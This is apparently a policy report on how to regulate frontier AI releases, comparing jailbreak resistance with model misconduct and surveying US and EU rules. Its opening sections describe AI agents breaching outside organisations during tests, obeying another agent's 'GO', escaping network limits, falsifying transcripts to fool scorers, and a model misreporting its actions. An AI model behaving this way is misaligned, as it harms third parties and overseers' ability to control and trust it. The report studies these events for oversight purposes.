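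In their written reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. A few refused. One stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles a jailbreak, with another agent in place of the user. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a standard jailbreak test, in which a person asks for forbidden help, would not have revealed the weakness.

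OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. In later tests, the instructions and software around its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, or perhaps none, since the agents relied on one another's discoveries.

The company also says that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is based on its late-August monitors, which it had improved using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

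### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations. The models were doing exercises run by the security company Irregular, in which they had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

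The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company shared its name with a real internet domain, and in four runs the model broke into the real company and took credentials. It also reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that in two of those runs the model wrongly concluded that the real company was part of the exercise. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

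A human tester given the same false instructions might also have attacked the wrong company at first, but Anthropic doesn't blame the configuration alone. It found that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the live internet, and that they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. The company calls these problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

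The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first review had missed its records. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), the company noticed the gap in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no new incident of equal or greater severity. Anthropic admitted it had hurried the first review and trusted Claude's own search of the records too readily.

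UK AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem. On 4 August, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the model was again running without cyber safeguards. Moving dangerous tests from companies to a public institute therefore doesn't remove the risk.

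The Medicare case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to assess. Rai (2026) mentions in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database. Because the model was experimental, a check at release would have come too late.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had dropped the plan because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission. It also used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done, and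 OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

These faults may be linked to an improvement in the model's persistence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. A model that is more persistent in getting around obstacles may also get around restrictions, as the model in the Hugging Face attack did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off.

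OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. She did not give a numerical threshold, such as the share of tasks in which a model may exceed its instructions, so outsiders can't judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, would have passed.

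The company said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. To check whether it fixed the problem, an outsider would need to see its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

Within two months, OpenAI held back one model over its conduct and released another despite weaker jailbreak resistance. This may reflect how serious each problem was rather than a general ranking of the two. Developers can also often compensate for weaker jailbreak resistance with classifiers or account checks, but a model that exceeds its instructions may do so for any customer.

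In a separate, earlier incident on 20 September, a model in training other than GPT-6.1 Astra got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI paused training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models in response. It had only recently resumed training, with the models' internet access cut off, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

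### Which checks could have caught these events

The table lists the checks most likely to have prevented or limited each event. A check did work in the cases of GPT-6.1 Astra and the September training run. The other entries are judgements about what might have happened.

| Event in 2026 | Did a user jailbreak the model? | Had the developer released the model? | Check that could have caught it |
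|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | No | Main model: no. GPT-5.6 Sol: yes, but with stronger safeguards | Monitoring of agents' reasoning during tests; better isolation |
| Three Anthropic breaches, disclosed in July | No | Opus 4.7: yes. Mythos 5: to vetted partners. Research model: no | A check of the network settings; live monitoring |
| Fourth Anthropic breach, January | No | No, it was an early version of Opus 4.6 | The same checks; a complete search of the records would have found it sooner |
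| UK AISI test of Mythos 5, reported in August | No | To vetted partners | Tighter limits on internet access; live monitoring |
| Medicare case | None reported | No, it was experimental | Probably monitoring of the model's actions |
| Contact with a public chatbot, September | No | No, it was in training | Monitoring, which raised an alert after 15 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test failures, September | No | No | Tests of conduct before release, which caught them |

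### What a release gate would have missed

A release gate applies only to models a developer wants to release. OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so even a perfect release test would not have stopped it. Opus 4.7 might have passed every jailbreak test and still attacked the wrong company, because its developer had switched off the safeguards those tests measure.

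Controls on training and testing have to start earlier. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it internally, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. Better isolation would help too, but researchers told Axios that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

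Requiring more ability tests before release could increase this danger, because testers run them with safeguards off. Suppose each round of testing has an independent 1% chance of causing an outside breach. If five organisations each test the same ten models, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If one organisation tests each model and shares the results, the chance falls to about 10%. A government that requires ability tests should therefore also set rules for containing them and avoid making several organisations repeat the same tests.

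Jailbreak tests also don't cover most of what went wrong. The agents in ExploitGym had permission to exploit software, but they attacked the wrong software and went too far. A model that resists every jailbreak could still exceed its authority while working for an honest user.

### Misuse and misconduct as separate risks

Jailbreak tests are still useful. They measure whether a hostile user can misuse a model, which is a different risk from misconduct by the model itself, so their failure to detect misconduct is little evidence against their value. A company that ignored jailbreaks because of the Hugging Face attack would leave its models open to misuse by hostile users.

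Counting the incidents of 2026 is also a poor way to compare the two risks. If safeguards prevent misuse, there will be few disasters to count, which is a reason to keep the safeguards. The misconduct came to light partly because the companies had records of their tests, while a customer who misused a model would try to hide it. A count also ignores severity. The known damage from these incidents was mostly stolen credentials, copied data and compromised servers, and successful help with a biological weapon could be far worse.

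The Hugging Face attack may make jailbreak resistance more important. OpenAI expects hostile groups to copy the attack's use of many cooperating agents and aim it at targets of their choice. Anyone who could jailbreak an equally capable public model might gain the research agents' capabilities and direct them. Some safeguards would help against both jailbreaks and incidents that involve none. OpenAI found that its public classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk work.

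This reply shows that developers need both kinds of test, but it doesn't show which should come first when time and staff are short. One reason to put control of conduct first is that a model's other results become less trustworthy if it will tamper with a test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, which the agents had produced while trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a regulator would want to settle the matter before relying on any transcript, including one from a jailbreak test.

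### Why conduct is harder to measure

In a jailbreak test, an attacker tries to make the model fail, and a forbidden answer is usually easy to recognise. To test conduct, researchers have to guess which circumstances will lead a model to misbehave when nobody wants it to, and their choice can greatly change the result. In OpenAI's tests before the incident, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A conduct test that used only tasks that models had already solved might have found almost nothing wrong.

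Rare misconduct is also easy to miss. If a model exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no cases. Once customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will exceed its authority about 100 times a day. A jailbreak tester can search for a rare weakness by changing the attack, but someone testing ordinary conduct may have to run many more tasks. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to GPT-6 Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

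Results for GPT-6 Astra show how uncertain such tests still are. OpenAI reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but it misbehaved more often than Sol in UK AISI's supply-chain simulations. Both results may be accurate for the situations tested, but an official who saw only one would be misled. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that a model can do better on alignment tests while its written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, which would weaken one of the main checks on its conduct.

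Officials may therefore give jailbreaks too much attention because someone can demonstrate them. In June, the US government acted against Fable 5 within days of hearing about a jailbreak that had got the model to repair code. By then, Claude models had broken into outside organisations in January and April, but nobody at Anthropic or in government knew. This shows that the problem people could see was not necessarily the most serious one. It doesn't prove that officials chose the wrong priority, because they can't respond to an incident that nobody has found.

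This difficulty is a reason to develop better conduct tests rather than wait for perfect ones. OpenAI's tests were good enough for it to give up a planned release. A regulator would need stronger evidence, preferably a result that another tester can reproduce, because it has to justify its decision to a company that disagrees. Until such tests exist, the regulator could require developers to count how often their models exceed their instructions, with safeguards both on and off, on tasks that outsiders help choose. Jailbreak resistance can remain a condition for release, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the model behaves well.

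### How long the affected organisations waited

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face the same day, a week after the main attack ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

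OpenAI spoke up quickly once it had made the connection, but it had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May, a team at the company had noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. Those signs did not reach the leaders who handled the first security incident in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and did not act on them.

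The organisations affected by Anthropic's incidents waited much longer to be told. The earliest of the first three incidents date from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, but the company discovered the faulty connection only in late July. It did not identify the January incident until August, about seven months afterwards. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. Two of the first three organisations had not noticed the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*), so they depended entirely on the company to find its own mistake.

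In these cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened, so a rule requiring companies to report incidents within days of discovery would have changed little. Regulators would also need to require developers to keep complete records and search them regularly, because developers can't report incidents they haven't found. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

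A company may also find an incident and not disclose it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to CNA, OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters did. A company may also respond slowly to an incident it detects quickly. During the September training incident, the alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, it had said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was in that class, OpenAI took about five times as long as it should have.

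Independent investigators can check a company's account only if the company gives them enough access. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not investigate the warnings from May or how OpenAI had responded. Anthropic has promised METR broader access to investigate Anthropic's incidents, including transcripts from other periods and permission for employees to share confidential information. That would let METR look for incidents Anthropic hasn't found, as well as explain the four it has disclosed.

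## Who may stop a release under American and European rules

METR can examine Anthropic's incident records because Anthropic agreed to it. Without such an agreement, an outsider needs legal authority to demand records or keep a model off the market. No American law requires a model to reach a set level of jailbreak resistance before release. European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack and reduce the risks they find. These developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can intervene afterwards.

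| Rules | Do they ask for jailbreak resistance? | What evidence must the developer show? | Who may stop or withdraw a model? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No, it concerns cyber abilities | Whatever the developer volunteers | Only the developer | People who use AI to break into computers; no new liability for developers |
| US export controls, as used on Claude Fable 5 | No published standard | No published requirement | The Commerce Department can require a licence to serve foreigners | Penalties are for breaking the controls, not for harm |
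| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | No binding requirement | Internal and external reviews | Only the developer | No legal penalty for breaking it |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No pass mark | Published safety plans and incident reports; in Illinois, annual audits from 2028 | Only the developer | Fines for breaking the reporting duties |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Yes, but without a number | Documented attack tests and a report on the model | The European Commission, without prior approval being needed | Fines for breaches; victims rely on liability law |

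### What the June executive order asks for

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), instructs federal agencies but only invites developers to take part. Agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Safeguards don't affect this decision, so two models with the same hacking skill would both be covered, even if an amateur could jailbreak one in ten minutes and the other took a specialist weeks. The process also leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

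Everything the order asks of developers is voluntary. They can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government's access comes before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may be months before the public gets the model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead described access up to 30 days before models are released more broadly, "pending the federal review". The developer doesn't have to wait for a favourable result, and the order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval before release.

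The order's "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" deals with flaws in ordinary software, so it is not the clearing house for jailbreak reports that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. The Treasury runs it with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and companies join voluntarily. It coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and decides which patches should go out first. If someone used a jailbroken model to find a hole in a bank's software, the clearinghouse could help repair that software, but the order gives it no role in repairing the model's safeguards.

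The government finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the government found anything wrong with the model or what OpenAI would have done if it had.

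### Export controls as a substitute for a licensing law

The ban on licensing applies only to the order's own provisions on frontier models, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require an export licence for Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline. The federal government can therefore force a model off the market without a law that lets it license AI.

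Export controls are badly suited to preventing jailbreaks. They restrict which people and countries may receive a technology, so they offer no protection against American criminals. They also can't take a Chinese open-weight model off the internet. And a company has few ways to contest the government's reasons, because Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency's actions in court.

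The government has used this power once and may not need to use it again. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the review process operated informally during its first eight weeks, without published criteria or defined timelines. She suggests that the companies probably went along with it because resisting would have been worse for them. She adds that for two weeks of that period only approved organisations could use GPT-5.6, and that the government has not published how it chose them. The government's requests are hard to call voluntary when the company receiving them has just seen a competitor lose its main product for 19 days.

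When the order came out, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, similarly warned that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball preferred to leave the tests to CAISI, a civilian body that could do most of its work publicly.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The company still decides whether to release a model, even if an outside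 reviewer finds that it is easy to jailbreak.

Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. It will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, then recommend better ways to respond, including under powers the government already has (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). The recommendations on existing powers could matter most, because those powers include export controls. If officials had a standard way to receive jailbreak reports and pass them to technical staff, they would depend less on a phone call from a chief executive.

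According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on the risks and the proper federal role. That puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. The group's announced task is to coordinate and advise, and Clayton has argued publicly against pausing AI development.

The main federal guidance to follow in the autumn came on 4 November, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners how to assess the AI systems that banks use. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that a bank's controls should depend on how much damage a failure or misuse could cause and how independently the system acts. Examiners should consider defences against prompt injection and ways to shut down a misbehaving agent. The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and it covers the bank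 rather than the developer. But it takes into account where a model is running, which both of the industry's jailbreak scales largely leave out.

### What Congress is considering

Congress has not passed a broad AI law, and the proposals differ on whether the government should be able to block a release. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to give the government that power and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed that independent auditors verify developers' safeguards against federal standards before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, but her Republican co-author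 has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The companies also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations of the most capable models mandatory, but CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". In the same month, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue (The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*). Anthropic received the export order two days after publishing the proposal. Amodei repeated the request in November, in an outline that also included risk assessments before training and evaluators with "employee-like access"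 (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). His request is consistent with Anthropic's objection in June, which was to the way the government used its power.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. If a developer's framework promises a test for universal jailbreaks before every release, the state could penalise the developer for skipping the test, but the law itself doesn't require that test or a particular result.

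*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to learn before writing stricter rules. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence for government bodies to check. This makes sense when nobody knows the right pass mark. It works less well as a deterrent, because SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

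The law does cover some risks that a release gate would miss. Developers must send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those models could include a research model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law instead follows California's approach, but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Some of what developers submit will be confidential. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing those reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would let more officials see the evidence,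 but not the public.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent annual audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, which a reader of its published report can't do. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within five months in 2026, so an annual audit might review all three release decisions after the last model was on sale.

California's SB 813 also sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess models for safety and risk, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.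 California doesn't yet have the shutdown power.

Congress could remove the state rules before they fully take effect. The September Senate draft would override state AI laws, and OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws that address the same frontier risks. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits that states could still add to. One signatory, FAR.AI, would probably gain work from mandatory audits. If Congress overrode state laws without giving any federal body the power to block a model, export controls would remain the government's main way of stopping one.

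### The EU's duty to test models under attack

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will.

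Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. This testing means deliberately trying to make the model fail, through jailbreaks or in other ways. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum number of testing hours.

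A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show they are meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning (further training). They also have to consider how they release the model, so good test results from the developer's own website are not enough for an open-weight model.

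METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how an imaginary developer might follow the Code. The developer groups risks into tiers, decides which safeguards each tier needs, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before release, it writes a detailed report on the model. It also gives independent evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that developers may choose others. A European developer therefore sets its own standard for release, much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4, but a public authority can question the result.

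The European Commission has been able to enforce the European rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

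The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before deciding. In an urgent case, it can act at once and hear the company afterwards. EU courts can review the decision and cancel or change a fine.

Fines go to public budgets and don't compensate people who are harmed. Revised EU product-liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, let people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software. A victim would still have to persuade a court that the safeguards were defective. A successful jailbreak may not be enough to show this, given that UK AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested.

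### How later enforcement differs from approval

Under the EU's system, a developer that is unsure about its safeguards can release the model, as long as it has done the required work and judges the risk acceptable. If the regulator has doubts, it has to find the evidence and act. Under an approval system, the developer can't release the model until the regulator is satisfied.

Suppose developers release 20 models a year, and one has safeguards that fail badly. A 30-day approval process would cause 600 days of delay in total. Enforcement after release would cause no delay, but the bad model might be on sale for 60 days before the regulator noticed and withdrew it. If reviewers always caught the bad model, approval would be worthwhile only if a day with that model on sale did more than 10 times as much harm as a day's delay to an average model. If they caught it only half the time, it would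 have to do more than 20 times as much harm.

A model that could help with a biological weapon could easily do more harm than that in a single day on sale, while one that can repair simple bugs probably wouldn't. The EU's power to order a recall does little once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so there is a stronger case for checking open-weight models before release.

Later enforcement can still prevent bad releases if developers expect to be caught. But if a company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks it has a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected cost is €60 million, little more than one day's sales. The threat of having to withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent, because the company could lose weeks or months of sales.

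### Why accountability has to come before a pass mark

If a law required a universal jailbreak to cost at least $10,000, a developer could choose the testing method that gave the highest estimate. FAR.AI's results show that the same model can look several times harder to break depending on how testers assume the attacker works. To check the developer's result, someone outside the company would need to see which attacks the testers tried, how long they spent, and whether they tested the version that customers will use.

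Inspection achieves little if inspectors can't act on what they find. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at the security company XBOW, which tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI. He says that evaluators have no veto, though they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it decides whether to release a model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. At OpenAI, release decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). The group and the committee can stop a release, but they don't have to explain to anyone outside why they allowed one.

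An official with the power to block a model should have to give reasons. If the Commerce Department had stated in June that the Amazon technique could get Mythos to build complete attacks, Anthropic could have tested that claim and, if it was false, asked for the order to be lifted. If the department had said that any bypass of a safeguard was unacceptable, critics could have asked why it left other jailbreakable models on the market. Without a stated reason, neither Anthropic nor Congress knew what evidence would change the decision.

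De Mooy accepts that the government should be able to review powerful models before release, but she objects to a review that depends on relationships and politics instead of published thresholds, time limits and results that people can understand. She points out that the government can be open about these and still keep its methods secret. For decades, export rules set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For jailbreaks, a regulator could publish the type of attacker a model must withstand, the hours and access testers will have, and what counts as a failure, but keep the prompts secret.

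Semafor's *View* partly defends the secret framework. It argues that the government doesn't yet have a good test to hide, because the science is about where aviation was in the 1920s, and that officials have good reason to keep private some of what they learn about hacking. But if nobody knows the right test, being able to correct a bad decision matters even more, and people can do that only if they know how officials reached it.

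An accountable official can inspect the evidence, give clear reasons and still approve a dangerous model. Officials who must justify their decisions also need a standard to justify them by, so a regulator can't put off setting a pass mark forever. But it can start with a rough one and improve it as companies and outside experts challenge its decisions. Even a precise pass mark couldn't be improved this way if nobody could inspect or contest it.

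The duty to give reasons could slow the response to an emergency. A law could address this by letting officials suspend a model immediately for, say, ten days, after which the suspension would end unless they had published their reasons. Under such a law, the government would have had time to examine the Amazon report but would have had to explain its decision about a week before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

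### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, combines a public standard with government inspectors inside the companies. Its premise is that the government should treat AI as it already treats nuclear material and dangerous pathogens.

The US standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a set of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They would also agree on the safeguards needed at each level, which would become stronger as the danger increased. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. A model's hazard level would serve the same purpose as the ability test described earlier for open-weight models.

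Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and would test whether safeguards protected each model from misuse and theft. Because they would be there during development, they could also monitor capability tests like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The proposal answers two of the four questions in the table well. It calls for safeguards that match the danger, and it lets examiners gather the evidence themselves. It doesn't spell out whether an examiner who finds weak safeguards may stop a release, or who would hear the company's appeal. The section on consequences mainly concerns AI for military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly ignore warning signs or misrepresent their systems could face civil liability and penalties.

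The comparison with pathogens is also limited because a model adds less danger once attackers can download one that is just as capable, whereas a virus is no less dangerous when another laboratory has it. The agencies would have to revise the hazard levels often, and companies would need to know whether a model's level could fall as well as rise.

Resident examiners at large banks have legal power over them. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that these examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace managers and, in extreme cases, close. Amodei compared bank examiners with the evaluators he wants AI companies to admit, but his evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if AI companies pick the evaluators, decide what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks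 much like an internal compliance department.

### Cost, delay, capture and political misuse

Hill also acknowledged that constant supervision is expensive and can protect large companies from smaller rivals. If an examination costs $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Anthropic's June proposal would avoid most of this problem by covering only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. But a small company can release a dangerous model too, so a rule based on a model's abilities would leave fewer gaps. Governments can also reduce the cost by accepting the same evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains in one document how the company plans to comply with both California's law and the EU Code.

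Concern about delay affected the June order more than any other objection. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier version, and PBS quoted him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. Defenders also lose time when a useful model is late. A fixed deadline would limit both problems, provided the law specified what happens when the regulator misses it. An understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through if missing the deadline releases them automatically, and could hold up every developer if they stay blocked.

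Capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they supervise, is a serious risk in a field with so few experts. The contributors to *Trust but Verify* illustrate how small the field is. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but a regulator would have to recruit from the same group of people. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a sector-wide warning system, recommends waiting periods before officials can move to the industry, panels with members from outside the industry, and technical staff employed by the regulator. Bank examiners face the same problem, and Hill noted that after a crisis, critics often accuse them of having been too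 close to the banks.

A government that can block models could also use that power against companies it dislikes. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when it received the export order. David Sacks denied any connection, but his denial was impossible to check because the reasons for the order were not published. The November framework would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds oversight boards, limits on how officials may use what they learn, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

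Opponents of a licensing law can fairly object that it would let a hostile administration interfere with every model release. But the administration already had that power in June through export controls, with no published standard and little court review. A law that required evidence and reasons would make political misuse easier to detect and challenge, as long as Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to avoid it.

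## How test results are put to the officials who decide

Officials who must justify blocking or allowing a model's release usually rely on someone else's account of the tests. Whoever writes that account chooses what to include, and the officials can check only part of it.

| Form of evidence | Who selects the findings | What the official can check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Whether the released model behaves as described | Tests the developer left out |
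| Pre-release access for CAISI or UK AISI | Government testers, within the access the developer allows | The full results, if the testers share them | Attacks the testers had no time to try; often any public record |
| Published institute report | The institute and the government it belongs to | The method and the figures | Working attacks; changes since the test |
| Private report from a rival or customer | The company that wrote it | Whether the attack works, if the report includes the prompts | Failed attempts; often a comparison with other models |
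| Spoken briefing | The speaker | Only what the speaker can answer on the spot | The number of attempts, the exact claims and a record of them |
| Safety case | The developer | Whether evidence supports each step of the argument | Doubts the developer didn't raise |

### What developers include in a system card

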